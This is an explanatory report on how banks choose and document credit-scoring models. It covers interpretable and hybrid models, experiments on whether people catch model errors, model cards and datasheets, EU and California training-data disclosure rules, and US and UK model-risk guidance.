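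On other data the gap varies widely. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The best black box beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by less than 0.05 on five of the datasets, by 0.10 on another and by 0.19 on the last. A bank can't tell in advance how large the gap will be on its own data, or which simple model to try. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods for yes-or-no predictions, and the size and shape of a dataset didn't predict which method would perform best.

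Rudin's favourite example is predicting reoffending. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was as accurate as COMPAS. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison that also found interpretable models as good as black boxes for this task. In the experiments by Frost and colleagues, 15 rules decided almost every reoffending case and were right 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the black box. But every model here is wrong about a third of the time. The simple models may match the black boxes because reoffending is hard to predict from these records by any method, and black boxes could do better on tasks where the data allow more accurate predictions. Vidal and Ferry say that single decision trees are "rarely competitive" on complex prediction tasks.

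Rudin objects that all such comparisons keep the data fixed. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The large improvements came when the team read the models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions, and corrected them. The clinicians who found two faulty questions in the head-injury model did much the same. A benchmark can't measure this advantage of readable models, because nobody corrects the data during the comparison.

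Defenders of black-box models can answer that even a small accuracy gap affects many people. A lender with 100,000 applications a year makes 1,000 more wrong decisions for each percentage point of accuracy it gives up. Some of those are refusals of applicants who would have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to help them. The evidence seems strong enough to justify requiring lenders to measure the gap before they use a black-box model, but too mixed to assume there is no gap.

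### Whether people catch more mistakes in a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a formula based on either two characteristics, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Half the participants could see the formula and half saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

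People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its good predictions than people who had the black box with eight characteristics. The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and the result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

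In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did harm. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who were warned corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to them. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the formula again did worse.

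The participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50, whereas a loan officer has more training and more at stake. But the British experiment on credit disclosure found a similar effect. People who saw the lending rule were less likely to notice that it ignored a large income. Results from two quite different tasks now suggest that showing people a formula can draw their attention away from the case.

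Most later studies have tested explanations added to a model's advice rather than readable models. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice even when it was wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a randomised experiment that compared explanations based on important features, on similar examples and on both. None of them helped people rely on the advice more appropriately than no explanation did.

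These results weaken Rudin's claim about finding mistakes, but only for people who handle one case at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartment their model would get wrong because they had seen in its formula how much it added for a bathroom. They say finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. A bank's validator also looks for cases a model will get wrong, so a readable model can help the validator even if it doesn't help the loan officer.

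The bank can help the officer by asking for her own view before showing her the model's recommendation, and by flagging unusual applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overseers must know they may override the model and must have practised on cases where it is known to be wrong, and that overriding it must not make them miss a target for cases handled. A bank can also measure whether its oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which covers items such as staff training, with a trial in which staff monitor the system and researchers count the bad outputs they catch. For example, a bank could add twenty wrong recommendations to a week's work. If the officers overrule only three of them, a completed checklist is little evidence that the oversight works.

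### Explaining only some decisions

Frost and colleagues argue that partially interpretable models can give large groups of people exact reasons for decisions with almost no loss of accuracy, even if the task as a whole needs a black box. Ferry and colleagues add that hybrid models let a bank measure the trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

One objection is that the people who get no reason may be those who need one most. The deferred applicants tend to have unusual incomes or mixed records, and in the loan example they also face the most mistakes. Coverage can be high overall but low among people who are refused. Suppose the hybrid decides 60% of 10,000 applications by rule, but most of those are approvals. If it declines 2,000 people, only 500 of them by rule, three quarters of those declined get no exact reason.

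Readable rules would make 300 more mistakes among the 4,000 deferred applicants. This is a better argument for choosing a partially interpretable model over a fully readable one than the fact that a black box would have given none of the applicants a reason. A deferred applicant might prefer a more accurate decision to an explained one, although nobody asks applicants which they prefer.

Groups may also get explanations at very different rates. The same 60% could consist of 70% coverage for 7,500 applicants with long credit histories and 30% for 2,500 with short ones, many of them young or recently arrived in the country. Frost and colleagues report coverage only for each dataset as a whole, so their results don't show how common such differences are. The bank could set a minimum for each group. Raising the second group's coverage to 50% would move 500 people from the black box to the rules,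 but any extra mistakes would fall on that group, so narrowing the gap in coverage may widen the gap in accuracy.

The visible rules may also make people trust the hidden part. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 people and a black box that made bail decisions using prohibited facts such as race or gender. People were 9.8 times as likely to trust the black box when it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same. A hybrid's rules are true, unlike those explanations, but a customer who has read three sensible rules could easily assume that the rest of the system works the same way. The bank can reduce this risk by stating whether a rule or the black box made each decision, and by publishing separate error rates for the rules and the black box.

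A list in which every rule leads to a refusal gives applicants shorter reasons, but the black box can still refuse applicants not covered by any rule. A stricter design would allow refusals only from the rules, so every refused applicant would get an exact reason.

Under the stricter design, if the only outcomes are approval and refusal, and only rules may refuse, everyone else gets a loan and the black box has no effect. It needs another use, such as selecting applications for a person to review. In the example above, staff would have to review the 1,500 applicants whom the black box would have refused, make their own decisions and record their reasons. At 20 minutes each, that would take 500 hours. The review also works only if staff decide for themselves, and an officer who knows that the black box selected an application may treat that as a decision to refuse. The bank should therefore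 mix in some applications that the black box would have approved.

### Choosing a model for loans

The bank should begin with the best readable model it can build, not with a hybrid. Because the rankings are unpredictable, it should try several kinds, including a scorecard, a small tree and an additive model with a few pairs of characteristics. It should also have someone who knows lending read the results and correct the data before it compares these models with anything else.

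Next it trains a black box on the same data to measure the gap in performance. The black box need not be used to decide real cases. The ICO reports that banks and insurers increasingly use black boxes as "challenger" models, to check a readable model's performance and find useful combinations of characteristics, while using the readable model for decisions about customers. The ICO expects them to document the challenger and, if its results influence real decisions, to hold it to the same standards as the main model.

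Suppose an additive model misclassifies 10.3% of the loans in the earlier example, compared with 10.0% for the black box and 10.6% for the hybrid. The bank then doesn't need the hybrid, because the additive model makes fewer errors and gives everyone a readable score. It may not need the black box either. On 10,000 test loans, the black box makes only 30 fewer mistakes than the additive model. If only one of those two models is right on 400 of the loans, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 20, so 30 is weak evidence that the black box is better.

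If no readable model comes close, the bank can work out what each increase in coverage would cost. The table divides the extra errors in the loan example into four steps. It uses assumed costs of £4,000 for each bad loan and £400 for each good customer turned away.

| Share of applicants decided by rules | Extra bad loans | Extra good customers refused | Cost per applicant who gains an exact reason |
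|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 30% | 2 | 8 | £4 |
| From 30% to 60% | 10 | 40 | £19 |
| From 60% to 80% | 20 | 60 | £52 |
| From 80% to 100% | 70 | 150 | £170 |

The bank can compare these prices with the alternatives. If an underwriter can decide an application and write down her reasons for £30, paying £52 for a rule to do it makes little sense. However, the table counts only the bank's losses. A good customer who is refused may lose far more than £400, and a bank that ignored this would choose too much or too little coverage, depending on which errors the rules add.

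Before it chooses a level, the bank should check which customers the model defers. It needs coverage and error rates for each group of customers, and separately for people it refuses. If a group has low coverage or high error rates, the bank can write rules for that group, collect better data about it or send its cases to staff. Where the law requires exact reasons for every refusal, coverage among refused applicants must be 100%, and Frost and colleagues accept that a hybrid may then be unsuitable.

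The ICO's guidance reaches a similar conclusion, but bases the choice more on the kind of data the model uses and how much the decision matters than on a measured gap. It says organisations should prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes for social and demographic data, and that the credit sector's own standards "largely dictate" fully transparent systems. This is close to Rudin's position. But the ICO also allows a black box if the organisation has considered the risks and added explanation tools that suit the field, and Rudin distrusts those tools.

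The guidance has no category for partially interpretable models. It lists 11 techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly black box, and it uses the term "hybrid methods" for challenger models. A lender that uses a deferring model should probably expect to justify the black-box part as if it were used on its own.

This requires a record of the choice. The ICO asks organisations to record how they selected a black box and what any unusual data, such as location data in a credit model, are supposed to show about a person. The loan bank should also record the error rates of every model it tried on the same test loans, the costs it assumed, the coverage for each group, and the name of whoever accepted the result. A validator can then repeat the comparison next year and check whether the black box is still worth having.

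## Model cards and records of training data

The bank's record of how it chose its loan model is mainly useful to the validator who will repeat the comparison. A manager at a subsidiary who wants to reuse the model for car loans needs something much shorter. For readers like her, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes the model card, a document of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model. For each of the card's nine fields, the table gives the question to be answered and a possible entry for the hybrid in the loan example, which decides 60% of applications by rule and defers the rest.

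| Field | Question | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version and type is it? | Version 3, built by the bank's credit team in 2025. A rule list that defers some cases to boosted trees. |
| Intended use | What is the model for, who should use it, and what should nobody use it for? | Unsecured personal loans, for the bank's loan officers. Not for loans secured on a car or a house. |
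| Factors | For which people or conditions might performance vary, and which of these did the developers test? | Length of credit history (tested) and ethnicity (not tested, because the bank doesn't record it). |
| Metrics | Which measures did the developers choose, at what pass mark, and why? | Coverage, bad loans approved and good customers refused. The boosted trees approve applicants with a default risk below 9%, because a bad loan costs ten times as much as a lost customer. |
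| Evaluation data | Which data did the developers test the model on, and why those? | 10,000 past loans kept out of training. |
| Training data | What did the model learn from? | 60,000 past loans made between 2019 and 2022. |
| Quantitative analyses | How well does the model do for each group, and for combinations of groups? | Wrong for 10.6% of applicants overall, with separate results for each group. |
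| Ethical considerations | Whom could the model harm, and what did the developers do about it? | A wrong refusal can push a borrower to a costlier lender. Refused applicants can ask for a review by staff. |
| Caveats and recommendations | What is still untested, and what should users do about it? | Untested on people who have recently arrived in the country. Send their applications to staff. |

The manager can find her answer in the second row. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing unsuitable uses from warning labels on food and toys. The loan model needs such a label because if she entered a car loan application, the software would score it like any other.

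The metrics row matters most to the people the model refuses. Suppose the 1,060 errors on the test loans are 460 bad loans that the model would approve and 600 good customers it would refuse. If it refuses 2,000 people in total, 30% of its refusals are wrong. A card that gave only the overall error rate of 10.6% would make refusals look far more reliable than they are. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing every type of error and explaining which ones the developers tried hardest to avoid.

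Developers can leave the training-data section of a model card nearly empty. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the data may be proprietary, and in that case ask for at least the basic make-up of the groups in it. One of the two sample cards in their paper, for a model that detects toxic comments, lists its training data as proprietary and gives only a general idea of the sources. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and that a standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

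### Why the card breaks results down by group

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. If most of the photographs in a test show lighter-skinned men, the average accuracy will look excellent despite these errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that faults like this became known only after companies had deployed their systems and the people affected had complained.

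Results for one characteristic at a time can also miss a problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so a Black woman had no chance of a job.

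The same thing can happen in a loan model. If four groups of applicants are the same size, and the model is wrong for 15% of young women and 15% of older men but 5% of young men and 5% of older women, the error rate is 10% for women, for men, for the young and for the old. None of these four figures shows that young women face three times as many errors as young men. A model card is therefore also meant to include results for combinations of characteristics.

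These results are less certain for small groups. If the bank tests the model on 2,500 people and it is wrong about 16% of them, the true error rate is probably within 1.4 percentage points of 16%. With 100 people, the true rate is probably between about 9% and 23%. Mitchell and colleagues ask for such ranges on the card. A bank that leaves them out may try to correct a difference between groups that is due only to chance.

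For a hybrid, the results by group need three more columns that a standard card doesn't have.

| Applicants | Number | Coverage | Error when a rule decides | Error when deferred | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 7,500 | 70% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| Short credit history | 2,500 | 30% | 12.0% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 60% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 10.6% |

The last column shows that the model does worse for people with short histories. The other columns show that the rules do worse for them too, so replacing the black box wouldn't be enough. Without those columns, the bank might reasonably blame the black box. The card should also give coverage among refused applicants, which was only 25% in the earlier example.

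These figures apply only to one version of the model. The sample card for the toxicity model compares version 1, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with version 5, which treated such terms much more evenly. Anyone relying on a card for version 1 would have misjudged version 5.

### System cards, FactSheets and TechOps

The standard card omits coverage because it describes one model, and coverage depends on how two models work together. The bank could write a complete card for its rule list and another for its boosted trees without mentioning how many applications each one decides. A system card describes the whole product, which for the bank includes the rules, the boosted trees, the pass mark, the officers who can override a decision and the letter sent to the applicant. Developers of large language models also call the long safety documents they publish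 with new releases system cards.

If the bank buys its model, it also needs to know who is responsible for the document. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) suggest that suppliers of AI services declare each service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance for customers to examine. They based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which manufacturers in many industries describe a product's origins and the tests it has been through. The law often doesn't require such declarations, so a bank that wants one should probably ask for it in the contract.

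*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for data, models and applications, designed for the EU's AI Act. The data team describes where the data came from and how the team cleaned them. The model team describes training and test results, and refers to the data document instead of repeating it. The application team describes the intended use and how people interact with the system, and refers to the other two documents. If two of the bank's models use the same loan records, the data team has to correct the description of those records only once.

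The separation works only if each document refers to a particular version of the others. Lucaj and colleagues therefore treat every issued version as fixed. If the bank changes its pass mark in March, it issues a new application document and keeps the old one, which still refers to the model and data used for February's decisions. Lucaj and colleagues tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a network that picks out human silhouettes in photographs and a safety system for construction sites, but not on a credit model.

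### What a datasheet would reveal about the loan data

The loan model's card describes its training data as "60,000 past loans made between 2019 and 2022". This is true, but it doesn't make clear the most serious fault in the data, which is that they include only applicants the bank approved.

Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet to bring out facts like this. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preparation and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance, and are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. One composition question is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. An honest answer from the bank would be that the larger set is all applicants and that the sample leaves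 out those the bank refused.

A model trained only on approved applicants can greatly underestimate the risk of default. Suppose a bank used to refuse anyone who had been in their job for less than a year, unless a branch manager knew the person and vouched for them. Out of 1,000 such applicants, managers vouched for 100, and five of those defaulted. A model trained on these records estimates a 5% default rate for people in new jobs, which is low enough for approval. If the true rate among all 1,000 is 20%, the bank will approve them all expecting 50 defaults, and 200 will default.

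Testing the model on held-out loans wouldn't expose the mistake, because those loans also went only to people the bank had approved. The 10.6% error rate on the card applies to the kind of applicant the bank used to accept, and the rate for other applicants is unknown. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. Until it does, it is assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same characteristics, and that belongs in its assumption record.

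Other questions in the datasheet would turn up further problems with the loan records:

- The motivation questions ask why somebody created the dataset. The bank created these records to collect repayments, so they may lack facts that would help to predict default.
- The collection questions ask how the creators acquired each fact and whether they verified it. Some branches may have checked income against payslips while others took the applicant's word for it.
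- They also ask about the period covered. If the bank let borrowers skip payments during the pandemic, a clean record from 2020 means less than one from 2022.
- Each loan has a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". If "defaulted" means three missed payments within two years, a loan made eight months before the bank extracted the data may count as good only because it hasn't had time to go bad.
- The preparation questions ask about removed records and about grouping numbers into bands. The two bands that Bücker and colleagues merged by hand in their scorecard would appear here. A related question asks whether anyone kept the raw data, without which a validator can't undo such a step.
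- The questions on uses ask whether the composition of the data could affect later uses. These loans were all unsecured, which is a good reason not to train a mortgage model on them.
- The maintenance questions ask who looks after the data. Somebody has to correct the training records when a borrower proves that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake.

Gebru and colleagues want the creators of a dataset to read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. A bank usually can't, because it made the loans years before anyone thought of training a model. It has to reconstruct the answers, and the person who knew why one branch's records stop in 2021 may have left. The documentation of public datasets has a similar weakness. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that the section on uses was the most complete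 and the sections on collection and processing were the least complete. Most of the faults in the loan data would belong in those last two sections.

A completed datasheet also does not prove what the data contain, as Gebru and colleagues say, so the validator still needs access to the records.

### Machine-readable records and provenance

Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in datasheets, because dataset creators benefit mainly from thinking about the answers. But a bank that retrains its model every year also needs a record that software can check. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons introduced Croissant, a format for such records. A Croissant file is a small text file that accompanies a dataset and builds on the vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. It gives the dataset's name, licence and source, lists the files, describes each column,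 and identifies the one that holds the outcome to predict.

The Croissant file can include a checksum for each data file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single loan record, the code no longer matches, and the bank's software can block training. A program can also detect that the income column has changed from monthly to annual figures, if someone recorded the unit. But it can't detect that refused applicants are missing unless someone has recorded that fact, so Croissant only supplements the datasheet.

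Datasheets aren't meant for tracing a dataset's history. Datasets often pass from one owner to another, and each may combine, relabel or rename them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources and creators and found that popular hosting sites often omitted or misstated the licences.

A bank can have the same trouble with data it buys. Suppose it adds a column containing a vendor's estimates of applicants' incomes. The vendor calculated them from postcodes and from shopping records licensed only for marketing. The bank's documents may correctly describe the column as "estimated income, supplied by vendor". But the bank would have to trace the estimates back to their sources to learn that it is using shopping records to refuse loans, which the licence doesn't allow.

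### Public summaries of training data

The EU and California now require public records of the data used to train the large models behind chatbots and image generators, but not loan models. These rules affect the bank mainly as a customer, for instance if it uses a language model to extract facts such as "irregular income" from bank statements. California's law also covers organisations that substantially modify a generative system for public use, so a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot for Californian customers may itself have to publish a summary of the training data.

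Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For newer models, the deadline is the day the model goes on the EU market, according to *Just in time* by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission supplies a template for the summary, which requires less information about licensed data than about other sources.

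OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a typical result. The seven-page document lists text, images, audio and video from public datasets, third parties, OpenAI's web crawler, users of its products and other AI models. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages. The template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources". OpenAI ticks "other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders.

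The size figures are very rough. The template has three bands for text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. GPT-5.5 falls in the top band, which has no upper limit. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard finds the questions about sources more informative than the size bands, which often group very different models together. But Maynard also reports that every developer ticks the box for publicly available datasets, which makes that question almost useless.

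Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had produced none. The EU's power to enforce the duty began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began and three months after the model went on the EU market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

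All three companies have now published summaries. AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, keeps a tally of 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that it thinks should have one but for which it found none. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of the summaries. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+. The grades reflect the lab's view of what the law demands, which is stricter than the developers' view. But the smaller developers have shown that fuller answers are possible with far less money.

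Claude Haiku 4.5, which Butler and colleagues used to write and answer questions about borrowers, is one of the 46 models without a summary. A bank that copied their design would have no EU summary for the model reading its applicants' files. The bank would also have to test how accurately the model reads a bank statement, because even a good summary wouldn't include that.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 disclosure topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, any copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law sets no standard form and allows estimates for datasets that keep changing. OpenAI's California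 disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model.

### Trade secrets and copyright

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 to stop it from enforcing AB 2013. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. In the court filing that Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, xAI says the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing its models.

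California replies that the summaries are ordinary product facts that help customers compare systems, and that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and, Popular AI reports, had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force.

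The published summaries make xAI's fears look exaggerated, since a competitor would learn very little from a description such as "legal and government resources". But the 12 topics are open-ended, and a future attorney general could demand much more detail. One appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

Copyright holders complain that they get too little information. Popular AI explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings may find a source and a range of dates in a summary, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The EU's summaries have the same problem, although one of their stated purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common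 Crawl without saying which version they used. Each version contains different pages, so a publisher can't check whether the one used included its articles. As of August, the lab had found no developer that named the websites it crawled.

A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose more, but the plaintiffs may still doubt the answer. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said such a small number "seems rather fanciful to me".

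Some details would help copyright holders much more than competitors. A publisher needs to know whether a developer copied its site and when. A competitor would also want to know how much text came from each site, how the developer filtered it and in what proportions it mixed the sources. A list of domain names and dates would answer the publisher's question without revealing the rest. xAI would still object, because it argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

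## Recording a model's assumptions

Users can have a complete list of the records a model learned from and still not know what those records show. They also rely on assumptions, which are things that must hold for the model's output to mean what they take it to mean. For example, when a loan model puts an applicant's risk of default at 9%, a loan officer takes this to mean that about nine in a hundred similar applicants will fail to repay. That is correct only if past borrowers resemble today's applicants and "default" means what the officer thinks it means. A false assumption is easy to miss because the model gives the same 9% whether or not the assumption holds.

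The bank can look for assumptions in five places. An assumption about the data might be that applicants it used to refuse would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same characteristics. An assumption about the target, the thing the model predicts, might be that three missed payments within two years are the sign of a loan that loses money. Using a scorecard that only adds up separate points means making an assumption about method, that £9,000 of debt is the same burden at every income. Assumptions about use concern what staff will do with the output, and assumptions about stability concern whether the patterns of 2019 to 2022 still hold.

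*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, requires more checking for models than for other calculations because models rest on assumptions. A bank has to test any important calculation for correct implementation, but for a model it also has to verify that the underlying assumptions are valid for the decision at hand. A datasheet doesn't verify those assumptions, since it can describe a bank's loan records perfectly without stating what the bank assumes they prove.

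### Cost as a measure of medical need

American hospitals use software to pick out patients who need extra help with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital automatically considered the top 3% for its extra-care programme. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

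But Black patients at the cut-off had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The program therefore scored them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients by health would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

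The developers knew that they were predicting cost. They needed a record that stated the assumption "next year's cost measures how much help a patient needs" and left space for evidence. They might have written there that sicker patients cost more, which is true on average and would have looked convincing. A test would therefore have been more useful than that evidence. Comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score would have exposed the problem, and the hospital already had the data to do it. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the gap in chronic conditions shrank by 84%.

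### Why asthma seemed to protect people

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program trained on the same data produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

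The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this care made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The team reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed, and chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. Caruana and colleagues later showed that an additive model displays the asthma effect as a separate term, which a doctor can find and remove.

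Held-out data would not have exposed the error, because the patients in it had received the same intensive care. Using the model relied on the mistaken assumption that a patient's recorded risk would stay the same if the hospital treated her differently. To test this assumption, doctors could list every condition that already changes a patient's treatment, and the developers could check whether the model treats any of them as protective. They could do this even with a black box, by comparing its predictions for pairs of records that differ only in the condition. However, this test covers only the conditions on the list, whereas the project team found the asthma rule by reading it in the model.

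Something similar could happen to the loan bank. Suppose its branches used to make monthly calls to borrowers who had defaulted before, and few of those borrowers defaulted again. The model learns that an earlier default adds almost no risk. If the bank then relies on the model and stops the calls, it removes the reason these borrowers rarely defaulted again.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Eight years before Obermeyer's paper, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) already told American banks to identify, justify and document any data they used as a proxy for something else. The guidance, usually called SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It also told validators to assess a model's key assumptions and work out how each affected the output. The documentation had to be detailed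 enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced this guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve still counts the number and importance of a model's assumptions among the things that make it inherently risky, and warns that several models can fail together if they share an assumption. For example, the bank's personal-loan and car-loan models might both depend on the same assumption about refused applicants, which is easier to notice if both models' records include it.

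SR 26-2 deals with assumptions mainly under conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. To validate conceptual soundness, a bank assesses and documents the design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, human judgements and selection of data. The Federal Reserve accepts "interpretability measures", which it doesn't define, as one substitute for evaluating a model's theory. A SHAP chart might count, and so might reading the rules of a deferring model. Neither would have shown that cost was a poor measure of need, because that fault lay in the choice of target.

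In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) lets a bank consider interpretability when it rates a model's complexity, so a model that is hard to interpret can face more demanding validation. Under the American approach, interpretability measures can instead help a black-box model pass validation. The British approach seems safer for assumptions, because those inside a black box are the hardest to find.

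Somebody also has to question what the developers wrote down, which both American texts call effective challenge. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC said it depended on incentives, competence and influence, and warned that a model's users rarely question results that benefit them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume has little reason to dispute an assumption that makes more applicants look safe. The agencies therefore suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, the new version keeps the general call for independence but leaves out such mechanisms. It also drops the requirement to review every model at least once a year.

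The agencies weakened their guidance on documentation more. In 2011, they wrote that model risk management would be "ineffective" without documentation. They now write that adequate documentation "helps to support" risk management, for example by providing continuity and tracking recommendations. They no longer mention readers unfamiliar with the model, and they have dropped the instruction about proxies. The PRA asks for more than the American agencies did even in 2011. A British bank's documentation should allow an independent expert to identify the key assumptions and replicate the model's results.

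Guidance differs in a similar way for models that a bank buys. In 2011, a bank was supposed to require its vendor to disclose the model's limitations and assumptions. The Federal Reserve now acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, and recommends that the bank understand the model anyway, monitor its results and document any changes made to suit the bank. The Federal Reserve doesn't explain how a bank can understand the design of a model whose methodology it hasn't seen. The PRA expects banks to verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to them, and to satisfy themselves that the vendor's model has passed checks as strict as their own.

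### Which banks and models the guidance covers

The American guidance isn't binding. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that failing to follow it will not by itself bring criticism from supervisors. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. An examiner is therefore unlikely to object to a missing assumption record until a false assumption has done damage.

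The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. They argue that oversight should match the risk a model poses, which is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of minor models. But a small lender's model can be just as wrong about an applicant as a large lender's. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models the same day (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

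SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence. In the design where a language model reads bank statements and a formula uses its answers, SR 26-2 therefore covers the formula but not the language model, even though the formula depends on the assumption that the language model reads the statements correctly.

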